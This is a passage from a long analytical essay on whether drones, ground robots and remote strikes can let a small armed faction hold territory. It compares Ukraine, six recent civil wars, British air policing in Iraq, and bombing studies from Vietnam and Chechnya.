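Radio contact is harder to maintain with a ground robot than with a drone. Channel 24 explains that hills and vegetation obstruct the signal, and that larger robot attacks will need links that resist jamming, such as optical fibre, or more AI on board. The robot's camera is also close to the ground, which limits what the operator can see. Defence24 notes that a reconnaissance drone usually has to provide the view from above, so one robot in an attack may depend on a second machine and a second crew.

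Jamming does not always work. The officers at Lyptsi said they lost no drones to it, and credited careful planning. Mud caused them more trouble. One explosive robot got stuck on the way to its target and a machine-gun robot got stuck on the way back, although the Russians destroyed neither.

More autonomy would make the machines less dependent on radio, but it would not solve the problems of mud and poor visibility. Fog and heavy rain can ground or blind most of the drones over a whole stretch of front at once, as fog did at Shusha, and infiltrators choose such weather to move. Soldiers also see badly in fog, but a sentry in a doorway can still hear footsteps and challenge whoever is coming. A force made up only of machines would be weakest in bad weather, and its enemies could use forecasts to plan their attacks.

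### A state behind the machines

Ukraine's front shows what machines can do for a mobilised state that makes drones by the million, trains crews in dozens of brigades and receives weapons and money from allies. An assault on the scale of Lyptsi would need up to a third of a 300-person faction for several days to take one position, and the faction would then have to find the infantry to occupy it.

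The comparison is partly unfair to the faction, because Russia has huge quantities of drones, jammers and artillery, and a provincial militia may have very little of any of them. Against a militia like that, a belt of drones might hold with far fewer crews, and 28 robots might well reach the trenches. A faction that took over a large army's stock of machines would also start with much of what Ukraine had to build.

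But Ukraine's army has an easier job in another respect, because it defends a line with the enemy on one side and its own state on the other. Behind the line, Ukrainian police patrol the towns, officials collect taxes, and most residents want the army to stay. A faction in a civil war might face hostile residents on both sides of its line, including in the towns its drones were guarding.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, who study how smaller wars spread dangerous capabilities, write that other armed groups have so far gained human skill from war zones, not AI knowledge. They cite reports that people linked to Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. A faction could hire veterans like these, but each would be one more person its leader had to pay and trust.

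## What happened to territory in civil wars fought with drones

Ukraine's army has the support of a working state. Factions in a civil war usually have much less support, so recent civil wars are a closer test of how drones affect territorial control. The table compares six civil wars in which drones played a large part. The troop figures are estimates by outsiders, and some are very rough.

| War | Who had drones | Main suppliers | Fighters on the ground | Territory that changed hands | Did control last? |
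|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2019–20 | Both sides | UAE for Haftar, Turkey for Tripoli | Haftar: about 25,000, plus mercenaries. Tripoli: local militias, plus up to 15,000 Syrians | Haftar reached Tripoli's suburbs, then lost the north-west | Yes, along a front near Sirte that a ceasefire froze |
| Ethiopia (Tigray), 2020–22 | Almost only the government | China, Turkey, Iran, UAE | Hundreds of thousands in all | The government took Tigray's capital and lost it. Tigrayan forces marched south and fell back | Only partly, and through a peace deal |
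| Syria, late 2024 | Both sides | Rebels made their own. Russia and Iran backed the government | Rebels: tens of thousands. Government: over 100,000 on paper | Rebels took Aleppo, Hama, Homs and Damascus in 12 days | Yes, with outbreaks of serious violence |
| Myanmar, 2021–26 | Rebels first, then both | Commercial parts for rebels, China and Russia for the army | Army: perhaps 150,000. Opponents: over 100,000 in many groups | Rebels took much of the borderlands. The army later recovered some towns | Mixed |
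| Sudan, 2023–26 | Both sides | Egypt, Russia, Iran and Turkey for the army, UAE for its rival | Army: about 205,000, plus militias. Rival: 100,000–200,000 | Khartoum, El Fasher and much of Kordofan | Mixed, and the war continues |
| Mali, to late 2026 | Both sides | Turkey and Russia for the army, commercial parts for rebels | Army: tens of thousands, plus about 2,000 Russians. Rebels: several thousand | Rebels took Kidal in April 2026 and left it in October | Not for the rebels. The army holds an almost empty town |

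### Libya and Ethiopia

Khalifa Haftar, who commanded the main armed force in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli in April 2019 with an advantage in the air. The United Arab Emirates operated Chinese-made Wing Loong II drones for him. Turkey began sending Bayraktar TB2s to the Tripoli government within weeks. Haftar had the better aircraft for most of 2019, but his infantry could not get through the southern suburbs. He made progress again only after Russian mercenaries from the Wagner Group joined the ground fighting that autumn.

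Early in 2020 Turkey sent the Tripoli government more drones, along with air defences, jammers, officers and thousands of Syrian fighters. In May the government's forces captured al-Watiya, Haftar's main air base in the west, and in June they took Tarhuna, his last stronghold near the capital. His troops retreated several hundred kilometres to Sirte. The pursuit stopped there, after Russia sent Haftar combat aircraft and Egypt threatened to intervene. The two sides signed a ceasefire in October. Drones had wrecked many of Haftar's convoys and air defences, but militiamen and Syrian fighters had to enter each town.

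In November 2020, war broke out in Ethiopia between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which ran the northern region of Tigray. Federal troops, helped by Eritrean soldiers and militias from the neighbouring Amhara region, took the regional capital, Mekelle, in less than a month. The Tigrayan leaders withdrew to the countryside and recruited heavily among people angry about massacres by the invading forces. They retook Mekelle in June 2021, after the government had held it for about seven months with a large army but failed to make the surrounding region safe.

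The Tigrayans then marched on Addis Ababa. According to War on the Rocks, the government reversed their advance, and analysts credited drones from China, Turkey and Iran. That seems plausible, because the Tigrayan columns depended on a few mountain roads, hundreds of kilometres long, and had little to shoot back with. But drones were not the only change, because the government had also called up huge numbers of volunteers and militiamen.

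The counteroffensive stopped at the edge of Tigray in December 2021. Drones could hit Mekelle, but the government did not try to use them to govern the city again. When fighting resumed in August 2022, large numbers of Ethiopian and Eritrean infantry took towns in the north-west of the region, with terrible loss of life. A peace agreement followed in November. Tigrayan politicians continued to run Mekelle in an interim administration, and the government regained influence in the region mainly through negotiation.

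### Syria and Myanmar

In both countries rebels built drones in workshops and used them to help infantry capture fixed positions. The results were very different.

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the Syrian offensive, had run most of Idlib province since 2017, with its own ministries, courts and tax offices. On 27 November 2024 the group and its allies attacked towards Aleppo, using small drones against vehicles and command posts. Aleppo fell within days. Damascus fell on 8 December, and President Bashar al-Assad fled the same day. Assad still had an air force when the attack began, but Russia was busy in Ukraine and his Lebanese ally Hezbollah was weak after its war with Israel. His conscripts were badly paid, and the 50 per cent pay rise he ordered on 4 December was for career soldiers.

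The collapse was so fast that it resembled a coup more than a military campaign. As each unit retreated, the next had more reason to expect defeat. The prime minister stayed at his post to hand over the ministries, and the rebels told officials to keep working. Drones probably helped start the rout around Aleppo, but they don't explain why garrisons farther south left before any drone reached them.

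The new government still needed many more people than had marched on Damascus. It dissolved the old army and began recruiting a new one. In March 2025, after Assad loyalists rose up on the coast, forces aligned with the government massacred Alawite civilians. In July the government failed to impose its authority on the southern province of Sweida. It had met very little resistance when it took the country, but it had trouble in the places where resistance continued.

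Myanmar's rebels took longer and had to fight for almost all the territory they gained. After the coup of February 2021, opponents of the army fitted commercial drones with small bombs. The drones were useful against the hilltop outposts from which the army controlled the roads, because the outposts' trenches had no roofs. In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies began a joint offensive near the Chinese border. Its drones bombed the outposts and its infantry then stormed them. By August 2024 it had taken the city of Lashio, including the headquarters of a regional military command.

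Myanmar's army responded by using its own drones, jamming its opponents' drones and conscripting soldiers. China wanted to restore its border trade, so it closed crossings to press the ethnic armies to stop fighting. One of them returned Lashio to the army in April 2025 under a deal brokered by China, although drones had not made the city impossible to hold. Later that year, the army retook several other towns on the same trade route by force. In the west, the Arakan Army, which had tens of thousands of fighters, held and administered most of Rakhine State. The groups that kept their gains had both infantry and some form of local government, but even they could lose a city under pressure from a powerful neighbour.

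### Sudan: a faction that failed to take the centre

Sudan's war is the closest of the six to the case of a loyal faction that starts inside the state. Abdel Fattah al-Burhan commanded the army, and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, usually called Hemedti, commanded the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), where his relatives held key posts. They carried out a coup together in 2021, then fell out over plans to merge the RSF into the army. When fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, the RSF quickly overran most of the capital. But Burhan escaped, most of the army stayed with him, and his government moved to Port Sudan on the Red Sea.

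Hemedti's force, the RSF, followed one leader but was never small. The EU's asylum agency, EUAA, reports estimates of 70,000 to 100,000 RSF fighters around the start of the war. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Mapping the Armed Actors in the Sudan Conflict* now puts the RSF at 100,000 to 200,000 and the regular army at about 205,000. It also counts some 150 militias fighting for one side or the other.

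Accounts differ on which side used drones first in Sudan's civil war. According to War on the Rocks, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) flew short-range drones in Khartoum in the first month, and the army then armed civilian drones with Ukrainian help. New Lines Magazine reports that the army had drones first, and that the RSF shot some down in early 2024 before acquiring its own. In either case, neither side was the only one with small drones for long.

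The army also obtained larger Iranian drones, which helped it retake parts of Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum, in early 2024. Retaking the capital took another year. In October 2024 Abu Agla Keikel, a militia leader who had joined the RSF the year before, changed sides again with tens of thousands of fighters. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies calls his militia instrumental in securing the east and retaking Khartoum. Army troops crossed the Nile bridges, fought through the centre and recaptured the presidential palace and the airport in March 2025. Aircraft and drones helped them, but the army could not have cleared the city without large numbers of foot soldiers.

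### The fall of El Fasher

The RSF's greatest success came in Darfur, the western region where it recruits most of its fighters. El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, was the army's last stronghold in the region. The RSF surrounded the city, built an earth wall around much of it, and attacked its people with artillery and drones while they were running out of food. It overran the city on 26 October 2025, after besieging it for more than 18 months, according to ICTJ's *At Least 6,000 Killed over 3 Days during RSF Attack* (2026).

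The UN Human Rights Office interviewed more than 140 victims and witnesses and documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days. The UN thinks the full toll is much higher. At least 4,400 of the victims died inside the city, according to Arab News' *Sudan's RSF committed war crimes, possible crimes against humanity in El-Fasher*, and many of the others were trying to escape. About 500 died when fighters fired heavy weapons into a crowd of 1,000 people sheltering in a university dormitory (UN News, 2026).

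El Fasher is evidence for both sides of the argument about residents' cooperation. The RSF captured the city although its residents largely feared and opposed the group, and it avoided much of the work of governing them by killing them or driving them out. But capturing the city took a large ground force and a year and a half, even though the garrison could not be resupplied by road.

### Strikes on distant cities

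Soon after losing Khartoum, the RSF began to use long-range drones, and in May 2025 it attacked Port Sudan with them. Nobody has settled which drones it used. Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab had identified six Chinese-made drones at Nyala, the RSF's main base in Darfur, and War on the Rocks gives their range as 250 kilometres. Port Sudan is about 1,500 kilometres from Nyala, so the drones either took off much closer to the city or were of another type. The strikes cut off the city's electricity and halted humanitarian flights, but the government stayed in the city.

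The attacks continued for another eighteen months, but the RSF never took the cities it struck. According to allAfrica's *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026* (2026), the UN counted at least 39 drone attacks on markets in the first half of 2026 and 16 on health facilities. Drones also struck civilian vehicles 20 times and fuel tankers or depots 17 times. The UN said the RSF carried out another 29 strikes on electricity facilities and fuel stations in 11 states between 20 October and 4 November. Those strikes caused blackouts that interrupted dialysis, surgery and water supplies for people far from any front.

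Khartoum suffered many such strikes after the army retook it, but commercial flights to the city resumed in May 2026, and about 4.65 million displaced people have returned home across Sudan. War on the Rocks interprets the strikes as an attempt to frighten people out of coming back. They may have deterred some, but they have not enabled the RSF to tax or police Khartoum. Albasha (2026), in *Sudan Military SITREP*, also judges that long-range strikes can do serious damage without necessarily changing who controls territory. Al-Monitor's *RSF turns to drones, new fronts as Sudan battlefield pressure grows* (2026) took that summer's wave of attacks partly as a sign of weakness, since the RSF was struggling to mount ground offensives beyond its strongholds.

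In 2024 the army bought eight TB2 drones and 600 warheads from the Turkish manufacturer Baykar for about $120 million. It has bombed Nyala repeatedly, but the city was still the RSF's administrative capital in November 2026.

### The fronts in 2026

Most of the fighting moved to Kordofan, the region between Khartoum and Darfur. The RSF completed its capture of West Kordofan on 1 December 2025. In February 2026 the army announced that it had broken the sieges of Kadugli and Dilling in South Kordofan, but an ACLED analyst told AP that both towns were still encircled (The New Arab, *Drone strikes in Sudan's Kordofan take a toll on civilians*). In *How do escalating tensions in the Middle East affect the Sudan conflict?* (2026), ACLED judged that by April neither side was close to a decisive victory, and it expected a long war of attrition or a lasting partition.

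El Obeid, the capital of North Kordofan, shows how a drone campaign can fail. The RSF massed troops around the city and hit it with 18 drone strikes in June, apparently to wear down the garrison before an assault. The army added air defences and jammers and used drones to intercept the RSF's. Only two strikes got through in the first three weeks of July, according to ACLED's *Where is Sudan's frontline moving next?* (2026). The expected assault did not come, but better defences were probably only part of the reason, because a new front in Darfur had forced the RSF to move some of its troops there.

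The army then attacked along the road from Khartoum to El Obeid. According to ABC Color's *Kordofán, la llave con la que el Ejército sudanés cerca Darfur* (2026), it retook more than 97 per cent of North Kordofan between August and late November, and by then was besieging En Nahud, the second city of West Kordofan. An ACLED analyst cited in The National's *Al Burhan's forces push towards RSF stronghold* (2026) said that extensive ground operations and air strikes had supported the advance, while battlefield losses and defections were weakening the RSF's ability to defend territory. Former RSF commanders also told the army how the RSF fought. According to allAfrica's *Sudan's Ongoing War of Defections and Resources*, this encouraged the army to attack in several places at once, so that the RSF could not rush reinforcements to a single point.

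In Blue Nile state, on the Ethiopian border, the army lost ground instead. The RSF and its allies overran the town of Kurmuk in March. In August the army was withdrawing from Kurmuk and the town of Geisan, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Battlefield Shifts As RSF Intensifies Operations in Blue Nile* (2026), so it had presumably returned to Kurmuk in between. A military analyst quoted in the article said the attackers had troops and drones operating from two neighbouring countries. Yet after months of fighting they held only small towns and villages near the borders, 65 to 70 kilometres from the state capital. The army kept large garrisons in all the main cities.

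Accounts differ on where the war is heading. Al-Ghwell, in *En Nahud and the beginning of the end of Sudan's war*, argues that the RSF is retreating to a stronghold in Darfur and has begun to fall apart. The National's *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (2026) describes a war in which neither side can gain a decisive advantage. The army has gained enough ground in Kordofan that the war is no longer a stalemate everywhere, but Darfur is the RSF's home ground, and the army has yet to show that it can hold territory there.

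### Drone deaths and territorial change

ACLED recorded 515 drone strikes in Sudan in 2025, which killed at least 2,670 combatants and civilians. Strikes rose by 81 per cent from the year before, and deaths by nearly 600 per cent. The UN's figures for 2026 cover only civilian deaths that it has verified.

| Period in 2026 | Verified civilian deaths | Of these, from drones |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | At least 1,390 | More than 80 per cent |
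| July to October | A further 840 | Nearly 520 |
| January to October | Over 2,230 | Over 1,630, nearly 73 per cent |

On these figures, drones killed roughly 185 civilians a month in the first half of the year and 130 a month from July to October. The army took far more ground in the second period. The comparison is rough because the UN may still verify more deaths from recent months and does not count soldiers. But it gives no sign that the deadliest months of drone attacks were the ones in which territory changed hands.

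### Mali and the capture of Kidal

Kidal, a remote town in northern Mali, was a stronghold of Tuareg separatists until the army and Wagner captured it in November 2023, with help from Turkish drones. The separatists kept fighting in the desert. In July 2024, near Tinzaouaten on the Algerian border, they and jihadist fighters killed more than a hundred Malian and Russian soldiers.

On 25 April 2026 the separatists, now called the Azawad Liberation Front, attacked the capital, Bamako, and bases in several other places together with JNIM, al-Qaeda's branch in the Sahel. The army and Africa Corps, the Russian force that replaced Wagner, abandoned Kidal, according to Soha's *Phiến quân JNIM gây thương vong nặng nề cho lính đánh thuê* (2026). The government had held Kidal for two and a half years with the help of drones that the rebels could not match, and lost it within days of the attack.

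The rebels held Kidal for nearly six months. The army bombed it throughout the summer, and the rebels then withdrew without a fight, saying they wanted to save their people and equipment. Malian and Russian troops moved in on 6 October. A month later they had advanced no farther, according to allAfrica's *Un mois après la reprise de Kidal, pourquoi l'armée n'a plus progressé* (2026). Almost all the residents had left, and neither the governor nor the civil administration had returned. A Malian analyst quoted there called the recapture a symbolic victory that left the balance of forces unchanged, and pointed to a supply line that was already long and exposed.

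Air power did more for the army at Kidal than in most of these cases. It achieved area denial by making the town too dangerous for the rebels to keep, so they left before any ground assault and soldiers then occupied it. The army can now keep the rebels out, but so few people are there that it has hardly anyone to tax, police or give orders to. Rebel fighters remain in the surrounding region, and on 5 November they claimed several drone strikes on army positions at Anéfis, to the south.

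JNIM exercises a different kind of power in the centre and south. At the end of November it attacked one army camp with explosive drones, blockaded the town of Tonka and forced schools to close, according to allAfrica's *Série d'attaques jihadistes contre l'armée et au domicile de Youssouf Toloba* (2026). Local sources said that gunmen had shot an imam in his field because he refused to pay the tax that JNIM demands. To collect such a tax, JNIM needs someone who knows which farmers have not paid. Its fighters reach villages far more often than it launches drone attacks. It carried out 96 drone attacks across the region from January to mid-November 2026, about nine a month, compared with 81 in all of 2025.

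### Whether anyone held territory with few fighters

No side in these wars held a large populated territory with only drones and a small force. The rebels in Kidal came closest in numbers, with several thousand fighters across a vast, thinly populated region, but they gave up the town under bombardment.

Syria's rebels ruled many more people per fighter. If the coalition had 40,000 fighters and the country had about 23 million people, there were fewer than 2 fighters per 1,000 people, a slightly lower ratio than in occupied Germany. As in Germany, the opposing army had ceased to exist and most officials were willing to work. A small faction could hope for the same luck, but its success would result from its enemies' collapse rather than from its drones.

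The RSF in Darfur is a more typical case. The region had something like ten million people before the war. If 100,000 RSF fighters were there, the ratio would be ten per 1,000 residents, the figure in Quinlivan's worked example. Even so, the RSF has fought its own allies over land and loot. It has also kept looking for more infantry despite its long-range drones and a wealthy patron, which suggests that drones can't do the work of infantry. Al Majalla's *RSF defections may tip the balance in the Sudan war stalemate* describes a reported training camp in Ethiopia that has room for 10,000 fighters and held about 4,300 trainees in January 2026. The RSF has also hired 300 to 400 Colombians, some of whom, according to the US Treasury, flew its drones.

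### Whether drones saved a side that was losing

Drones probably helped to save the governments in Tripoli and Addis Ababa. Both were in serious danger, received better drones from abroad, and then drove back attackers whose convoys had to travel along exposed roads. But Tripoli also received thousands of Syrian fighters, and Addis Ababa mobilised a large part of the country. A faction of 300 people in the same position could have destroyed the convoys but would have had too few people to occupy the towns the enemy left.

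In Myanmar, drones helped the army make a partial recovery, as did conscripts and Chinese pressure on its opponents. Assad's government fell despite its air power and foreign drones, because too few soldiers were willing to fight. Long-range drones let the RSF keep hurting the army after losing Khartoum, which may have improved its bargaining position, but they did not enable it to retake the capital or stop the army's advance through Kordofan.

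Drones therefore helped a losing side most when its enemy was on the move and it still had troops and a functioning government. They helped much less in regaining control of people who had turned against it. Ethiopia's government could stop the march on its capital with air strikes, but it needed a political settlement to return to Mekelle.

### How long an early lead lasted

A lead in small drones lasted at most about a year in Sudan and about three years in Myanmar, where the army was slow to see their value. In Syria, the rebels needed their lead for only 12 days. A short lead can matter a great deal if the enemy is already close to collapse, but a faction cannot easily know this in advance.

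Which side led in larger drones depended mostly on foreign governments. Turkey's first TB2 drones reached Tripoli within weeks of Haftar's attack. In Sudan, the army had Iranian long-range drones for more than a year before the RSF used comparable ones. Competition then shifted to air defence. By September 2025, the defence publisher Janes had verified three crashes of the army's Turkish-made Akıncı drones, and RSF footage appeared to show part of a Chinese-made air defence system. In February 2026, an Akıncı destroyed one of these systems.

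Tigray never caught up with the Ethiopian government in drones, because hostile forces surrounded it and no foreign government could easily send it aircraft or air defences. Mali's rebels have not acquired drones comparable to the army's Turkish ones either, and use small ones instead. A faction that seized a state's arsenal might therefore keep its advantage in large drones for years if its rivals had no patron able to supply such drones. Both sides had drones in all of these wars except Ethiopia's. Foreign states supplied both sides in Libya and Sudan, while the rebels in Syria, Myanmar and Mali built their own or adapted commercial models.

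### Limits of the comparison

The table covers six selected wars, all of which featured drones prominently. It would not include a rebellion that a government crushed with drones in the first weeks, because no civil war would have followed. In most of the six wars, foreign patrons sent money, advisers and fighters at the same time as drones, so the effect of the drones cannot be cleanly separated from that of the other aid. The fronts in two of the wars were still moving in late November 2026, and much of the news from them comes from the armies themselves.

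Troop figures are unreliable because militiamen come and go, commanders exaggerate, and many fighters are loyal to their tribe or district before either coalition. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies lists one army-allied Darfur group at about 35,000 troops in its text and 10,000 to 15,000 in its table. Estimates of defectors also vary widely. ABC Color cites reports that several thousand commanders have left the RSF, while a military expert quoted by allAfrica puts the total number of defectors in the hundreds, or perhaps a thousand.

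Counts of drone strikes and deaths also vary by source and date. Sudan Tribune (2026) gives an earlier count of 472 strikes in Sudan in 2025, while ACLED's later total is 515. The same article attributes at least 2,200 deaths to drones since the start of the war, fewer than ACLED now records for 2025 alone. Small Wars Journal's *Drone War Comes For Civilians in Sudan* (2026) cites a figure of 478 people killed by drones in 2026 up to 12 March, whereas OHCHR (2026), the UN Human Rights Office, had information on more than 500 civilian deaths up to 15 March. ACLED's total of at least 59,000 deaths in the whole war excludes people who died of hunger or lack of medical care, and ACLED considers it almost certainly too low.

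Errors of this size matter more for claims about trends, such as whether drone deaths fell after June 2026, than for the finding about small forces. Even half of the lowest estimate of RSF strength, 70,000 fighters, would be 35,000. The more serious gap in the evidence is that nobody in these wars tried to hold a province with a few hundred people and thousands of machines, and the drones they used still depended heavily on human crews.

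## Whether watching and striking from a distance can replace residents' cooperation

Several colonial powers ruled millions of people with small armies and much better weapons than their opponents had. No side in the recent drone wars managed this, so it is unclear how much of the earlier success came from the weapons.

### Machine guns and local rulers

At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army of about 26,000 used artillery, rifles and Maxim machine guns to defeat perhaps 50,000 Sudanese fighters in a morning. It killed more than 10,000 of them and lost fewer than 50 of its own. About two-thirds of the British-led army was Egyptian or Sudanese. In 1903, fewer than 800 African soldiers under British officers captured Kano, one of the largest cities in what is now northern Nigeria.

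The column that took Kano was far too small to govern the surrounding area. Frederick Lugard, the British high commissioner, kept the region's emirs in office or replaced them with relatives who would work with him. The emirs went on judging disputes and collecting taxes, and kept a share of the money. By the late 1930s, fewer than 400 British administrators oversaw some 20 million Nigerians, mostly through local rulers.

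These rulers also mattered when people revolted. In 1906 rebels at Satiru, near the city of Sokoto, defeated a company of mounted infantry while much of the British garrison was elsewhere. The Sultan of Sokoto, whom the British had installed three years earlier, stayed loyal and sent his own men to fight the rebels until more troops arrived. With their machine guns days away, the British might have lost the city if he had joined the revolt.

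MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, attributes such victories to political conditions. Colonial governments of the nineteenth century had determined backing at home, little foreign interference, access to local collaborators and the freedom to choose their battles. They lost many of these advantages in the twentieth century. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, MacDonald found that colonial governments were significantly more likely to lose to insurgents after 1918. By then their armies had aircraft, radios and motor vehicles, so better weapons evidently didn't make up for their political losses. But they lost several advantages at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the loss of collaborators mattered by itself.

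The collaborators MacDonald describes include powerful go-betweens such as the emirs, while Kalyvas focuses mainly on residents who pass on information. A faction with few people could copy Lugard by making deals with mayors, clan elders and militia leaders. It would then need fewer people of its own because it would rely on theirs, but each of those leaders could later make a better deal with a rival.

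### Air policing in Iraq

In 1920 a revolt spread across much of Iraq, which Britain had occupied during the First World War. Britain suppressed it with about 100,000 British and Indian troops, at a cost of roughly £40 million. Winston Churchill, who became colonial secretary the next year, wanted a cheaper way to hold the country. In October 1922 the Royal Air Force (RAF) took command there with eight squadrons, on the theory that a few aircraft could do in hours what took a marching column weeks.

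A British officer usually sent a defiant tribe an ultimatum, for instance to hand over rifles or pay a fine. If the tribe refused, aircraft bombed its houses and herds, and kept coming back so that people could not harvest their crops or sleep at home. The British expected the tribe's leaders to give in once ordinary life became impossible.

Using aircraft helped Britain cut its annual military spending in Iraq from about £20 million in 1921–22 to less than £7 million a year later. Some of the saving would have come anyway, because the revolt was over and Britain would have sent many of its soldiers home.

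Bombing punished people quickly but was much less useful for deciding who ran a town. In late 1923 the RAF bombed villages near Samawah, on the Euphrates, whose sheikhs had defied the Iraqi government, and killed more than 100 people. It also repeatedly bombed Sulaymaniyah, in the north-east, where the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud Barzanji had declared himself king. Most residents fled, but the government regained the town only when Iraqi soldiers marched in during July 1924. Mahmud kept fighting from the hills until 1927 and rebelled again in 1930. Mali's army had a very similar experience at Kidal a century later.

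The squadrons also had a lot of help on the ground. When the RAF took over, Britain still had several infantry battalions and armoured car companies in Iraq, as well as about 5,000 Levies, recruited largely from the Assyrian Christian minority. As the British and Indian infantry left, a new Iraqi army and police force took over much of their work. Pilots who saw tents in the desert could not tell from the air whose they were, so the RAF stationed intelligence officers in the districts to hire informants and work out which village belonged to which tribe.

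Major General Charles Gwynn wrote in a British handbook of the 1930s that an armed rebellion offered soldiers no "definite objective", because they had to hunt elusive bands who mixed with neutral people (quoted in MERIP's *The New and Old Classics of Counterinsurgency*, 2010). Aircraft reduced the number of British soldiers needed in Iraq by much more than they reduced the total number of people needed to govern the country.

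### Armies that drive past the village

Governments have become worse at defeating insurgents since the nineteenth century, even though their weapons have improved enormously. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) attribute this to armies' reliance on vehicles. Soldiers on foot have to buy food in villages, hire guides and talk to people, so they learn who belongs there. When vehicles carry the soldiers and their supplies, they have less contact with residents and may struggle to tell insurgents from their neighbours, and end up punishing the wrong people.

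"Rage Against the Machines: Explaining Outcomes in Counterinsurgency Wars" examines 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments won about four-fifths of the wars before the First World War but about two-fifths of those afterwards, and armies with more vehicles per soldier did worse. The paper also compares two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, one of which had many more armoured vehicles than the other.

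In a 2010 reply, *It's All the Rage*, Smith and Toronto argued that the evidence did not show mechanised armies to be worse at counterinsurgency. MacDonald's account also offers a rival explanation. Armies acquired vehicles in the same decades that empires lost legitimacy and insurgents gained foreign backers, so the effects are hard to separate using a correlation over two centuries.

Later research on Iraq is more mixed. Van Wie, in *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, summarises two studies he did with Jacob Walden. Using monthly data for each Iraqi district from 2004 to 2008, they found that mechanised units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. They suggest that armour gives a crew time to check its target, while a soldier in the open has to fire back at once. Marius Mehrl's separate analysis of many conflicts from 1986 to 2016 found no significant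 relationship in either direction.

This is encouraging for a faction with robots, because nobody has to fire a ground robot's gun in self-defence, so its operator could wait even longer than a tank crew before shooting. But the faction would also have to learn who lives in the town, and in the best example in Van Wie's article, that took a lot of patrolling on foot. When an American armoured brigade arrived in the city of Ramadi in 2006, insurgents controlled most of it and were carrying out close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade used tanks and armoured vehicles to clear them out. It then set up 12 outposts across the city and sent out more foot patrols, and residents' information helped it find the remaining cells. Violence fell steadily over nine months. Van Wie concludes that the way a force operates matters more than its equipment, but he still thinks soldiers on foot are vital for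 gathering information.

An army made up entirely of machines would be far outside the range of Lyall and Wilson's data. It would have even less casual contact with residents than a motorised army, but unlike soldiers driving through, its cameras could watch one street for weeks. Lyall and Wilson's result is therefore a reason to expect such an army to have trouble getting information, but it doesn't show how well sensors would make up for that.

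### Bombing and control in Vietnam

The United States dropped twice as many tons of explosives in the Vietnam War as in the Second World War. It also kept monthly records of who controlled each South Vietnamese hamlet, so researchers have been able to check how bombing affected control.

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, studied more than 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969. American district advisers had filled in questionnaires, which the military used to rate each hamlet on a five-point scale from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. They used pilots' reports of where the bombs fell, and counted a hamlet as bombed if an air attack came within two kilometres of its centre.

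The insurgents' hamlets were bombed about ten times as much as the government's, so a simple comparison would be useless. The researchers therefore began with hamlets that had the same rating in July, and looked at how those bombed in September had changed by December. The percentages below come from their counts and leave out hamlets under full government control, because only ten of those were attacked.

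| Control in July 1969 | Moved towards the government: not bombed | Moved towards the government: bombed | Moved towards the Viet Cong: not bombed | Moved towards the Viet Cong: bombed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly government | 12% | 1% | 25% | 36% |
| Contested | 29% | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| Mostly Viet Cong | 50% | 39% | 3% | 4% |
| Fully Viet Cong | 49% | 26% | – | – |

In every row, the government did worse in bombed hamlets than in unbombed ones, although the difference among contested hamlets was small enough to be due to chance. The government was gaining ground across the country in these months, but it gained less in the bombed hamlets.

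Commanders may have bombed places where they already expected to do badly. To try to rule this out, Kocher and colleagues took account of how strong each side was in the surrounding district and matched bombed hamlets with very similar ones that were not bombed. They also used ratings from July and August to predict where bombs would fall in September, and then examined what followed the predicted bombing. This last method assumes that, once September's rating is taken into account, the earlier ratings affected December's only through the bombing. That is a strong assumption, because insurgents may have had friends in a hamlet for years. One version of the method implies that bombing moved a hamlet nine steps on a five-step scale, which is impossible, so the direction of the result is much more believable than its size.

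*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) gets around the same problem by using a rounding step in the algorithm that the US military used to decide which places to bomb. The algorithm combined answers to 169 questions into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded the score to a whole number. A hamlet that scored 2.49 became a 2 and one that scored 2.51 became a 3. The two were practically identical, but the first was more likely to be attacked, and which hamlet fell on which side was close to random. Comparing places just above and just below these thresholds therefore shows the effect of the bombing itself.

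Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and made people less likely to take part in non-communist civic groups. The chance that a Viet Cong guerrilla squad was operating nearby was typically 38 per cent, and in the version of the study published in 2018, an average amount of bombing raised it by about 27 percentage points. Dell and Querubin also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on overwhelming firepower on one side, while the Marines on the other put more effort into living in villages and winning people over. Insurgents plausibly attacked more on the firepower side, and residents there had worse opinions of the Americans.

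Both studies fit Kalyvas's argument that violence backfires when people can't avoid it by behaving well. Kalyvas co-wrote the first, but Dell and Querubin reached a similar result independently, with a stronger design.

Jason Lyall's study of Chechnya suggests the opposite. He compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random with similar villages that it had not, and found that insurgent attacks fell by about a quarter in the shelled ones. Kocher and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that Chechen rebels were locally organised, so a frightened village might have been able to make them leave, whereas Vietnamese villagers had little hope of influencing the Viet Cong's hierarchy. The second is that Lyall measured attacks rather than control. Insurgents may attack less in a village because they have lost it, or because they run it and have nobody there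 to attack.

Random violence may have helped suppress attacks in Chechnya, but Russia also had tens of thousands of troops there, and later relied on Akhmad Kadyrov, a Chechen former rebel, and his local militia to do much of the governing.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

An armed drone can often kill one guerrilla without harming the family next door, at least when its operators know who the guerrillas are. Bombing in Vietnam was not that precise, so the Vietnam studies may be too pessimistic about modern weapons. The American drone campaign in Pakistan's tribal areas, which peaked around 2010, is a better test of precise strikes, but researchers disagree about what it achieved.

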